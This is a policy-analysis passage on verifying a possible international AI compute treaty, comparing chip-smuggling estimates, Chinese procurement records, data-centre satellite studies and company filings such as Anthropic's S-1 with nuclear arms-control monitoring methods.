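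According to Bloomberg's investigation, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 processors, equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, unaccounted for. Together in one place, these processors could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in under nine months.

Nuclear inspectors use the same subtraction, and the result has the same weakness. Missing chips might be in China, but also in a warehouse or at a site nobody had inspected. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China.

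The new indictment also complicates Epoch AI's total, which treats Supermicro and Megaspeed as separate cases with different suppliers. If Shao's orders for Megaspeed were among the servers in the original Supermicro case, Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice. If they were not, Megaspeed obtained more chips than its import records show.

For much of 2025, Nvidia denied that smuggling was a significant problem. In May its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion and noted that the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tonnes. Nvidia later argued that building data centres from smuggled products made no technical or economic sense, because it did not support or repair them. It also said it had visited Megaspeed and found no evidence of diversion.

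The argument about the weight of a server is weak, since smugglers can use freight companies. The argument about support is better, but independent repairers had already begun to provide it. In August 2025 Gamers Nexus, an American YouTube channel that reviews computer hardware, released a documentary about the trade. Its presenter, Steve Burke, met buyers, middlemen and repairers in East Asia and filmed restricted cards in their hands. This is good evidence that a market exists, but the shops he filmed are too few to show its size. The Financial Times reported, on evidence that included sales contracts, that over $1 billion of AI chips reached China between April and July 2025.

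Nvidia's denials have since become much less credible. Huang resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, according to Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The governments of Singapore and Malaysia have said they investigated where chips went. Combs (2026), in *Suspects conspired to divert Nvidia products to China, US Justice Department claims*, reports that Nvidia is cooperating with law enforcement. None of this proves that Nvidia knew of any smuggling. But Nvidia profits from chip sales, so its own count of the chips at Megaspeed's sites is not ideal evidence.

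The order of discovery was also different from that in Khan's case. Reporters described a large Chinese market in 2024, well before the biggest prosecution. They were able to because sellers advertised and were willing to talk.

### A server is not a centrifuge part

Nuclear procurement is easier to recognise than AI chip procurement because many of the parts are unusual. Centrifuges need very strong steel or aluminium in uncommon shapes, and electrical converters that run at uncommon frequencies. Few factories can make these parts and few legitimate customers want them. A small trading company that orders thousands of centrifuge rotors is therefore suspicious, but one that orders servers may be starting a cloud business. Customs codes do not help much to identify AI servers, which can fall under the same broad heading as other computers.

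A chip smuggler also needs fewer purchases, because a server arrives ready to use. Libya had to collect many kinds of components from different countries and assemble them, and it never had a working enrichment plant. One broker arranged a single $120 million order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese company, according to reporting that CNAS cites. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, those chips could reach Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days.

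Such an order is hard to notice because there are so many legitimate buyers. Another 2,400 H100s would not stand out among the millions of H100-equivalents whose owners Epoch AI could not name. This order was still large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia to check that the equipment was properly installed, but the chips reportedly went to China anyway.

Nvidia can identify an individual product by its serial number and knows its first customer, whereas an aluminium tube may carry no mark. This ought to give AI monitors an advantage over nuclear ones, but outsiders rarely see a serial number, and the list that links it to a customer is private. The number on a server's case will also do little to help inspectors who fail to notice that the server is a dummy. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes certified distributors and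 digital waybills that would follow each shipment. CNAS proposes that chips run software that lets owners prove the chips are not in China. Either measure would mainly help governments and manufacturers, unless they published the results.

Each resale of a smuggled chip adds a middleman and makes the supply chain harder to trace. But resellers have to find customers, so they also produce listings, photographs and price quotes that analysts can use. A company that imports chips for its own use through a private front produces none of these. Epoch AI can only guess how common this is, and assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through dealers.

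### Renting the chips instead

A Chinese developer can avoid smuggling by renting chips abroad, which leaves no customs record. Megaspeed's ordinary business was housing chips in Southeast Asia and renting computing power to Chinese companies, so those companies could have used its Nvidia chips even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. The three smuggling estimates cover only chips that physically entered China, not chips rented abroad.

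For years American rules generally permitted such rental. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to a Chinese-headquartered company. It also covers data centres that take on such customers later, and gives those that already had large Chinese customers 90 days to get a licence. Exporters now also need licences to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Bureau thinks chips are especially likely to be diverted from there. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt from this requirement.

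Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100 at 8-bit precision:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

A Chinese developer could rent 750 H100s without passing the threshold and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days. The rule adds together data centres that are linked to work as one, but a developer might still rent from several unconnected ones.

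Data centres and exporters must now investigate their customers, including the customers' indirect owners. This could produce the records needed to trace rented compute, but the companies would hold them and have no duty to publish them. Even the Bureau may struggle to find out when a customer in Singapore is acting for one in Shenzhen. It is also unclear how much past rental was lawful, because Morrison Foerster considers some of the Bureau's statements about earlier arrangements contestable.

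### One country's rule and a shared agreement

All of these investigations concern compliance with American law. China never agreed to go without Nvidia's chips, so a Chinese laboratory that trains a model on smuggled H100s breaks no promise its government has made to other states. Libya, by contrast, had joined the NPT, though Pakistan, where Khan was based, had not. The crates on the *BBC China* were therefore evidence that Libya was violating the treaty.

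The smuggling estimates are therefore a poor forecast of cheating under an AI treaty. China has little reason to help the United States enforce an export ban aimed at China, but under a treaty it would have accepted the limits itself and might expect American compliance in return. Its officials could question the dealers and buyers whom foreign reporters have to approach under cover. The AI Futures Project assumed such cooperation when it estimated that the two governments could locate all but about 300,000 chips. That is fewer than Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled into China.

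A government that wanted to cheat would withhold that help, and outsiders would again have to rely on tracing imports. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest looking for a surge in chip imports far beyond what a country's declared data centres need. They also list ways to evade this check, including using older chips and making chips domestically. A Huawei chip that goes from a Chinese factory to a Chinese data centre doesn't pass through customs, and neither Nvidia nor the American government has a record of the sale.

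## Chinese-language records as a source on AI development

Huawei's sales within China leave no customs record, but those involved often publish information about them. For example, a local government might announce that a data hall is finished, a developer might file an environmental report, or an army unit might invite bids for a contract. Chinese law requires many of these disclosures, and until about 2022 foreigners could read most of them online.

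### A naval reactor in Sichuan

In one nuclear case, such records corrected the analysts' own first guess. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California were studying a mountain site near Leshan, in Sichuan province. They suspected that China was building a reactor there to make plutonium or tritium, a form of hydrogen used in warheads. They concluded instead that it was the prototype of a reactor for a large warship, as Rising and Tang (2024), in *Secret China project revealed by satellite images to be nuclear propulsion system*, reported. The argument had four steps:

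1. Procurement documents showed that the 701 Institute, which develops China's aircraft carriers, had bought reactor equipment "intended for installation on a large surface warship". The purchases belonged to the Nuclear Power Development Project, also called Longwei ("Dragon Might").
2. Contracts for steam generators and turbine pumps pointed to a pressurised water reactor with a second water circuit. This suits a ship's engine, whereas a reactor that only makes plutonium needs no turbine.
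3. The researchers placed the project at Base 909, which has six other reactors. They relied on documents that helped identify the site and on satellite images from 2020 to 2023, which showed demolished homes and a new water intake.
4. Only the United States and the Soviet Union ever pursued nuclear-powered cruisers, so the warship was most likely an aircraft carrier.

The images alone were unlikely to correct the first guess, because any kind of reactor needs land and water. The useful documents, many of them mundane, included personnel files, a citizen's complaint about noise and dust, and an environmental impact report that described the project as "secret".

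Jamie Withorne of the Oslo Nuclear Project reviewed the work and found it convincing, but was less sure about the third step. She thought the project was probably at Base 909 and "could potentially" be in the building the researchers had identified. The documents also gave no date for a carrier. Matthew Funaiole, a specialist on China's military, doubted that China's next carrier would be nuclear-powered.

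A year later, a photograph from the Dalian shipyard showed what looked like a reactor containment structure inside an unfinished carrier, according to The War Zone's *Strong Evidence That China's Next Carrier Will Be Nuclear* (2025). The defence publisher Janes concluded that the ship would have two reactors. This supports the fourth step well, though it doesn't establish which building at Leshan houses the prototype.

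### What the records can show about AI

Each kind of record covers a different stage of a project, and most describe intentions better than results.

| Record | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tender notices | What a buyer wants, and by when | The buyer may cancel or change the order |
| Award notices | The winner and often the price | No proof of delivery, and secret purchases are missing |
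| Company registries | Founding date, capital, address and owners | The registered owner may be a front |
| Environmental and energy approvals | Planned buildings, equipment and power use | Plans change |
| Job advertisements | Where a team works and what hardware it uses | The company may never fill the post |
| Patents | What an organisation is working on | They usually appear 18 months after filing |
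| Papers and theses | Methods, hardware and collaborators | Authors can leave out whatever is sensitive |
| Local news and official announcements | Start of construction, completion, claimed capacity | Officials want to attract investment |

An announcement can reveal work that no satellite would detect. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that a 1,000-chip cluster had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model (James 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training is further training of a model that has already learned from its main body of data. The cluster used Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Epoch AI counts each as 0.76 H100s, so the cluster was equivalent to about 760 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten think sites of roughly this size are hard to spot. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, the cluster could exceed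 the draft treaty's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in about four days.

Shenzhen's government presumably published the news to promote Huawei, which is based in the city. If a treaty banned the work, the government would have a strong reason not to publish such news.

### Counting the army's AI contracts

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has studied purchases by China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), on a larger scale. For *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), CSET took 343 AI-related equipment contracts from more than 66,000 procurement records published in 2020 by PLA units and state-owned defence companies. According to CSET, its researchers sorted the contracts by hand into seven categories and used an AI research assistant to check their coding. More than a third of the contracts were for intelligent and autonomous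 vehicles.

The study also concluded that the PLA seemed to be spending about as much on AI as the American military, according to The Record's *China's PLA has made 'extraordinary progress' in procuring AI for combat*. This estimate of total spending is much less certain than the list of contracts, because it has to allow for purchases that the PLA never published.

In a later, larger study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and a language model, and checked a subset of the model's results by hand. For the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts, they added information from company websites and business registrations.

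Nearly three-quarters of these organisations were companies that reported no state ownership. But 11 of the 15 biggest winners were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. The first figure relies on companies' own reports, and McFaul and colleagues think many of the apparently private companies almost certainly have indirect or hidden links to the state.

They also report that the number of notices was 16 per cent higher in May to December 2024 than in the same months of 2023, but their counts, 1,249 and 1,039, give an increase of 20 per cent. They take the increase as a sign that the PLA was buying more AI. That is plausible, but the PLA may also have published a larger share of its purchases.

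For a treaty on compute, the prices are more informative than the trend. The 2,090 notices that listed a price total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each on average, enough to buy roughly eight H100s in 2025. The goods include drones, logistics systems and virtual-reality platforms. The notices are therefore good evidence of how widely the PLA is adopting AI, but not of who is training the largest models.

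*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals, in which the Chinese military (PLA) describes what it wants to buy. CSET found evidence in them that the PLA is seeking advanced American-designed chips, and used this to argue against relaxing export controls. A request shows that a unit wants such chips, but an analyst would need at least an award notice, and preferably evidence of delivery, to find out whether it got them.

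### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Records about individual data centres bear more directly on compute limits. The most detailed recent example of their use is *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia based on satellite images and Chinese documents.

The images show three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern zone has far fewer cooling towers than the others, so Cottier and Bye excluded it as unsuitable for powerful AI chips. Epoch AI's cooling model gave a total of 286 MW of IT power for the four apparently complete buildings in the other zones. Huawei's documentation mentions servers designed mainly for training and running large models, which suggests much of the campus is for AI.

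Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists only 170 MW as operating. One of the four buildings had not opened, and Epoch AI multiplied each building's capacity by 76 per cent, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding development zone. This local statistic lowers the estimate by about a quarter, and Epoch AI could not have obtained it from photographs of the roofs. But it is an average for the whole zone, so Huawei's halls may be fuller or emptier.

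Epoch AI also used documents to estimate when the unopened building would open. A local government announced that the building had finished its "completion acceptance filing" around 23 September 2026. Epoch AI took this to mean that the structure was complete and allowed three months for installing the servers, which gave an opening date of around 22 December.

To estimate the number and type of chips, Cottier and Bye assumed that each building holds the chips Huawei was selling about four months before the building opened. This gave 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They found that this was only about 11 per cent of the 910C chips sold by the end of March, which shows that Huawei had enough chips to fill the buildings but not that it installed them there.

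Horinger has about 7 per cent as much compute as Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. The uncertainty in the estimate for Horinger alone would allow anything from 3 to 12 per cent. At 40 per cent efficiency, the campus would need almost a year to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

The 7 per cent figure compares two individual sites rather than national totals. After a broad search of China's main data centre regions, Cottier and Bye found two other sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, one in Wuhu owned by Huawei and one in Ulanqab owned by the company VNET. A Chinese developer could also use several sites or rent chips abroad.

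Horinger's figures imply about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, roughly half of what Koopmanschap and Barten assumed in working out which sites stand out. A cluster of Huawei chips therefore gives off about twice as much heat for the same compute than they assumed, which makes it easier to find. This advantage for outside monitors would shrink if Huawei's chips became more efficient or China could buy Nvidia's best chips.

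### Plans, units and words

Chinese announcements often describe projects long before anything is built. One report suggests that the Horinger campus could grow to 50 buildings, but in August 2026 Epoch AI could see only one new building under construction. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a planned site of about one gigawatt at Ulanqab, which might begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. This comes from unnamed people familiar with the project. The same article says Inner Mongolia has signed about $27 billion in AI computing projects, but signed projects are even further from completion than those put out to tender.

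Analysts can test some claims against what the hardware could do. In August 2026, Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* used technical papers and supply-chain data to examine several such claims, including one by the food delivery company Meituan that it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. This method can expose claims that exceed what the hardware could do, but it can miss false claims that stay within those limits.

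Readers can also misinterpret computing figures if they overlook the numerical precision. According to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a national programme aimed to raise China's computing capacity to 300 exaFLOPS (3 × 10²⁰ operations per second) at 32-bit precision in 2025. An H100 chip performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second at that precision, so the target equals about 4.5 million H100s. A reader who instead used the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s common in training would get 300,000.

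Translation creates similar problems. The Chinese word *zhineng* can mean artificial intelligence, but it also appears in the names of "smart" meters and door locks. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) draws on more than 850,000 military procurement records and uses two keywords, one of them *zhineng*, to flag 1,617 tenders. Someone has to read the tenders found this way, which is why CSET added a second stage of sorting.

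Readers of Chinese can also overinterpret a notice. CCAS's *China-PLA* describes a military tender for an analysis model of a ship's nuclear power system. Chinese military enthusiasts took it as a sign that a nuclear-powered carrier had entered the evaluation stage, although the tender was only for a model.

The army also chooses which contracts to publish. McFaul and colleagues warn that their data contain no classified documents and may not be representative. A government that knew foreigners were counting its tenders could classify the important ones, and the public total might then fall while the actual total rose.

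### Closing the databases

China has restricted foreign access to many of these sources. The China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI) is a portal estimated to hold over 90 per cent of the country's scholarly publications. On 1 April 2023 its foreign subscribers lost access to theses, conference papers, statistical yearbooks and census data, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal 'damages knowledge'*.

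Bloomberg's *China restricts overseas access to corporate registry databases* (2023) reports that the Shanghai data company Wind had stopped showing its corporate registry database to overseas clients. People familiar with the change attributed it to regulatory requirements. A Wall Street Journal article quoted in beSpacific's *China Locks Information on the Country Inside a Black Box* reports that access to patents and procurement documents was also restricted.

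The Journal also reported that published research had helped prompt the database restrictions. Unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, in a passage quoted in ChinaTalk's *China's Data Crackdown, ChatGPT Crime*, said the restrictions "began in earnest" after reports based on public information alarmed senior officials. They mentioned work by CSET and by CNAS, which published its smuggling estimates later. CSET's *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid* confirms that the centre was notified of changes to its CNKI access, but many university libraries were too, so the notice is little evidence of the motive.

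Beijing also had other reasons. Its rules on sending data abroad had taken effect in September 2022. In April 2023 it widened its counter-espionage law, and the authorities targeted the local offices of consultancies such as Bain and Mintz, according to Bloomberg's *China limits data after US research spurred alarm, WSJ says*. AI was not the only sensitive subject. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) reports that a Chinese master's thesis on CNKI had been a crucial source for a 2020 paper on the origins of COVID-19. The think-tank reports probably sped up the closures and influenced which databases Beijing chose to close, but they are unlikely to have been the only cause.

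When analysts publish a finding with its source, they show officials which source to close. Analysts can save copies first, but this does not protect access to new records. They can also withhold the source, but then nobody else can check their work.

The closures have been far from complete so far. CSET could still collect military award notices from as late as December 2024, well after the cuts at CNKI. One likely reason is that hiding tenders would keep thousands of small companies from bidding to supply the PLA, whereas cutting foreigners off from theses does China very little harm. Analysts can probably rely longest on records that Chinese institutions need for their own business, though officials may also have left these records open because they reveal nothing important.

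CSET researchers argued in Time that closing off the data was a strategic mistake for China, since responsible outsiders would understand the country less well. The researchers have an interest in access to the data themselves, and a government that wants to hide something may prefer to be misunderstood. Their argument would be stronger under a treaty, when China would want other states to believe it was complying. The 1972 agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union prohibited each country from interfering with the other's national technical means of verification, and an AI treaty could similarly forbid the parties to withdraw agreed kinds of public record.

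Such a clause would also have to serve Chinese monitors of American AI. Some Chinese groups already do related work. The South China Sea Probing Initiative, a think tank in Beijing, uses public tracking signals to follow American military ships and aircraft. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government institute, publishes estimates of national computing power that include the United States. But no prominent Chinese group seems to estimate the compute of individual American sites, as Epoch AI does.

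Lack of access is probably not the main reason, since anyone in Beijing can download a Nebraska air permit or Epoch AI's database. But a Chinese official who doubted the American figures would have to rely on American analysts or China's own intelligence services.

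## Company filings and statements as declarations

American AI companies publish a good deal about themselves, and some of their executives could go to prison for lying in these publications. Monitors in Beijing or elsewhere could treat what the companies publish as declarations. In arms control, a declaration is a party's own account of what it has and does, which others test.

Nuclear safeguards start from declarations. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, reviews 24 tools the IAEA uses to evaluate states and asks which would work for AI. One is the physical inventory listing, in which a nuclear facility reports the type, quantity, form and location of all its material. The IAEA compares the list with what its inspectors find on site and with outside information such as news reports. States can also volunteer more than is required, for example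 by reporting monthly instead of yearly.

The AI counterpart would be a list of all the hardware in a data centre. Krawec rates this as hard to achieve because it needs an international body with the power to demand such lists. She would keep the lists confidential, as the IAEA does. For now, outsiders have to work with what companies publish for other reasons.

### The price of a false statement

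How far a monitor should trust a company's statement depends partly on what a lie would cost the company.

| Kind of statement | Example | Main penalty for a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Securities filing | Annual report, share prospectus | Investors can sue for their losses, and executives who wilfully lie in a periodic report face up to 20 years in prison |
| Report required by AI law (California) | Safety report under SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation |
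| Report required by AI law (European Union) | Technical documentation under the AI Act | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Voluntary model report | System card | No specific penalty, though general laws against deception may apply |
| Press statement | Announcement of a new data centre | Usually only embarrassment, unless it misleads investors |

The European rules come closest to a treaty declaration. A developer must notify the European Commission when a model for the EU market passes 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, which is also the limit that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. The developer must also record how much compute it used and provide that record on request. Under the Commission's guidelines, it can estimate the amount with either the parameter formula or the chip formula, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30 per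 cent.

But the compute figures go to officials, who must keep them confidential. The Act does require the Commission to publish a list of the models it considers a systemic risk, so the public could learn that a model passed the threshold, but not by how much. A model that a company uses only internally, or only outside Europe, may never appear on the list.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish a report with each new model, and the largest developers must also explain how they manage catastrophic risks. The law protects employees who report certain dangers. It does not require anyone to publish a compute figure, and its penalty is small for companies of this size. The European maximum, by comparison, is 3 per cent of revenue, which would be $1.4 billion for Anthropic, based on its annualised revenue of more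 than $47 billion in May 2026.

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and tests. Krawec notes that system cards have become widespread among frontier developers since 2019. SB 53 lets a developer put the required information in its system card, so one card may contain both required and voluntary statements. Developers choose whether to include training compute, so outsiders have an official figure for Llama 3.1 but not for GPT-4.

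### What Anthropic told investors

Securities filings carry the heaviest penalties, but they are about money. The best recent example is the S-1 that Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October 2026. A company files an S-1 before it first sells shares to the public.

*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, but by 30 June had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Some of its power contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases.

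Anthropic must also pay three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026). Google's share is $121.3 billion, Amazon's is $110 billion and Microsoft's is $44.9 billion. Anthropic owes the money only as the companies deliver the capacity, so these figures describe future capacity. Its purchase and lease obligations total $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due within a year, according to an amended filing of 10 November reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

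Capital spending is therefore a very poor guide to the compute of a company that rents. Epoch AI puts the cost of a complete data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt, so Anthropic's $482 million would pay for about 13 MW. But Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic was already using 1.19 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, which would need roughly a hundred times as much power. Capital spending may become a better guide, since Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company plans to set up its own data centres.

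Financial disclosures can also reveal who will use a site, which satellite images rarely do. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced the debt behind part of Anthropic's expansion to five named data centres with a combined 1,428 MW of IT power. Project companies borrow $15.2 billion to build the centres and lease them to Fluidstack, which provides the capacity to Anthropic. Another company borrows $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, which it leases to Anthropic. Almost none of this appears on Anthropic's balance sheet, but the lenders needed to know whose payments would support the debt.

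Disclosures about customer concentration are less informative. American accounting rules require a company to report when a single customer provides 10 per cent or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer. In mid-2025 Nvidia reported that two unnamed direct customers accounted for 23 and 16 per cent of a quarter's revenue. Nvidia's direct customers include server makers and distributors, so even their names might not have revealed who ended up with the chips.

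### From dollars to gigawatts

If a company builds its own data centres, an analyst can estimate its new capacity from its capital spending. Epoch AI puts the cost of a gigawatt of IT power at $38 billion, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networks and $12 billion for the building, land and utilities.

In July 2026 FactSet (2026) expected Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend more than $690 billion on capital projects in their 2026 financial years. Some of that is for warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud servers. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) put the AI share of the five companies' spending at roughly 75 per cent. That gives:

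$690 billion × 0.75 ÷ $38 billion per GW ≈ 13.6 GW

Each step adds some error:

| Source of error | Alternative assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Non-AI spending | AI share of 65 to 90 per cent | 11.8–16.3 GW |
| Cost per gigawatt | $50 billion, an upper figure from Nvidia's Jensen Huang | 10.4 GW |
| Timing | Companies pay six months before a site opens | 10.4 GW |
| Leases | Companies also obtain capacity through finance leases | More than 13.6 GW |

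The timing error is large because spending is growing so fast. Epoch AI found from the five companies' quarterly and annual reports that their cash capital spending had grown by about 70 per cent a year since 2023. At that rate, spending was only 77 per cent as high six months earlier. If loans let the companies pay after a site opens, the error is in the opposite direction.

Leases are likely to become a bigger problem. Epoch AI's spending figures leave out new finance leases, which commit a company to future payments but require little cash at signing. The five companies' operating cash flow has grown by only 23 per cent a year, and in June Epoch AI projected that capital spending would overtake it around the third quarter of 2026. FactSet reports that the companies are turning to debt, share issues and large leases. As they lease more, their capital spending will account for a smaller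 share of the capacity they control.

The answer would be about 7 GW if the first three errors all lowered it, and could exceed 16 GW with a high AI share and some leases. The year's final accounts would remove only the considerable uncertainty in the spending forecast. According to The Next Web (2026), Wall Street's consensus for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

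The cost figure looks reasonable. The combined debt comes to about $35 billion per gigawatt if the TPUs in the Anthropic deals fill all five data centres, and about $45 billion per gigawatt if they fill only one gigawatt. Neither number includes any money the developers paid from their own funds.

Such an estimate can reveal that an industry is growing much faster than its known sites suggest, but it is poorly suited to finding a particular violation. A hidden site with 100 MW of IT power, enough for about 100,000 H100-equivalents, would cost $3.8 billion, or about half of one per cent of the five companies' combined spending. The errors in the total are too large for an analyst to detect a site of that size. The same purchase would be much harder to hide in the accounts of a company that normally spends a few hundred million dollars a year.

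### Khazna's steel structures

Announcements by Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, show how unreliable press statements can be. In October 2024 the company announced a 100 MW data centre in the emirate of Ajman, with 20 halls of 5 MW each. The Federation of American Scientists later compared Khazna's announcements with satellite images.

| Date | Khazna's statement | What satellite images show |
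|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | None | Two fenced construction yards and some storage units |
| 14–15 October 2024 | Work has begun | The outline of the site and the start of a road |
| 3 April 2025 | None | Incomplete foundations, with bare ground to the east |
| 21 April 2025 | "Steel structures now complete" | No image from this date |
| 28 May and 10 June 2025 | None | Pale slabs, probably concrete, over the dark foundation layer |
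| 22 August 2025 | None | Metal framework nearly complete, with the eastern end still exposed |
| 13 November 2025 | None | Much of the roof in place |

The October 2024 statement was accurate, and a free Sentinel-2 image from the day before was enough to confirm it. The claim about the steel was almost certainly wrong in its ordinary sense. The image from 3 April is not conclusive alone, because builders had another 18 days before the announcement. The images from May and June are stronger evidence because they show workers still laying the floor that the frame would stand on. The Federation of American Scientists allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". If it did not, the company announced them about four months early.

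Khazna's target dates moved too. Khazna's *The largest single building data center in the UAE at 100MW* (2024) gave two targets that don't obviously fit together. The company said it was "on track" to complete the facility in 15 months, which would be January 2026, but expected it to be operational by the third quarter of 2025. Khazna may have been counting from the first site work in 2024, or planning to open some halls before finishing the rest. In April 2025 it set a new date of December 2026 for what it called the "initial project phase", at least 14 months after the earlier original target.

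The new date, December 2026, was much more realistic. It was 26 months after the announcement, and the Federation of American Scientists says data centres usually take 18 to 30 months to complete. On 8 December 2026 the project was apparently close to that target. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) described Khazna as "set to deliver" the Ajman centre.

Reports of the cost also varied. MEED's *Construction begins on Khazna data centre in Ajman* put it at about one billion dirhams ($272 million), while Khazna announced a "multi-billion-dirham investment". By Epoch AI's rule, a 100 MW site costs $1.2 billion (about 4.4 billion dirhams), excluding servers. Khazna's description therefore seems more plausible than MEED's figure, which may cover only part of the work.

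In February 2026 the Uptime Institute, which rates the reliability of data centres, certified the Ajman site. The certificate was for the design documents (Channel Post MEA, *Khazna Awarded Tier III Certification for Ajman Data Center in UAE*), so it did not show how far construction had got.

Khazna had a commercial reason to overstate its progress, and the exaggeration was easy to catch because observers knew where to look. A company breaking an AI treaty would want to understate its progress or say nothing. The Ajman case is good evidence that monitors should check announcements against images, but it is a weak test of whether they would catch a company concealing its progress.

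### What investors have no reason to ask

Investors can lose money if a company lies about its assets, so they pay people to check. In the TPU deal, the racks are the lenders' security if Anthropic stops paying, so the lenders release their money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive and have a direct interest in confirming that the hardware exists. A treaty monitor benefits from these checks without paying for them, although the lenders don't usually publish what they find.

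The SEC does not itself verify that company filings are accurate. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has vouched for its accuracy. Honest disclosure depends instead on auditors, banks and the threat of lawsuits.

Investors mostly worry that a company has less than it claims, while a treaty monitor worries that it has more. An accountant would have no reason to object to $3.8 billion of correctly recorded servers, even if a treaty forbade them.

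Companies also do not have to tell investors about anything too small to affect the share price. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed for its V3 model, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $1.4 million. Anthropic's obligations for the coming year average that much every ten minutes. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost $1.4 billion. Investors would want to know about that, but the company could include it in a larger total for computing costs. Ordinary accounts do not list training runs separately, and they need not separate the cost of training from the cost of serving customers.

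Filings also contain little about what a model can do. A company has to warn investors about dangers to its business, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's filing. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found only a brief mention of existential risk and thought Anthropic was playing down the danger. Securities law is concerned with losses to shareholders and does not require a company to publish the results of its tests for dangerous abilities.

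### Governments and private companies

States run nuclear weapons programmes, keep most of the details secret and publish no audited accounts of their material for investors to challenge. Public financial information is therefore much better for American AI than it ever was for plutonium. But inspectors can measure the nuclear material that a state declares under safeguards, while AI companies face no such inspection.

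Company filings are covering more AI developers, at least in the United States. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to listed companies, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, sold shares to the public in June 2026. Parekh expects OpenAI to go public next year. But a listed parent can include its laboratory's figures in larger totals without reporting them separately, as Google does with DeepMind's share of its chips.

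Unlisted companies can leave nearly everything out of their public statements. DeepSeek publishes no financial accounts, so the best source on its compute is its technical papers, and it decides what to put in them. Huawei publishes an annual report but not the number of AI chips it sells. The Emirati company G42 backs Khazna, and according to Data Center Dynamics, the investment firms MGX and Silver Lake have been minority shareholders since April 2025. Those firms can ask for construction reports, but the public saw only the claim about the steel.

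A government that wanted to cheat could also interfere with the disclosures. Since 1977, American securities law has allowed the head of a federal agency, acting under the president's authority, to exempt a company from its duty to keep accurate books on a matter of national security. If the United States secretly had a company build a cluster for it, it could lawfully weaken the records that other treaty parties relied on. China would have even less disclosure to interfere with, since DeepSeek files no public accounts.

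## Progress in software that leaves no physical trace

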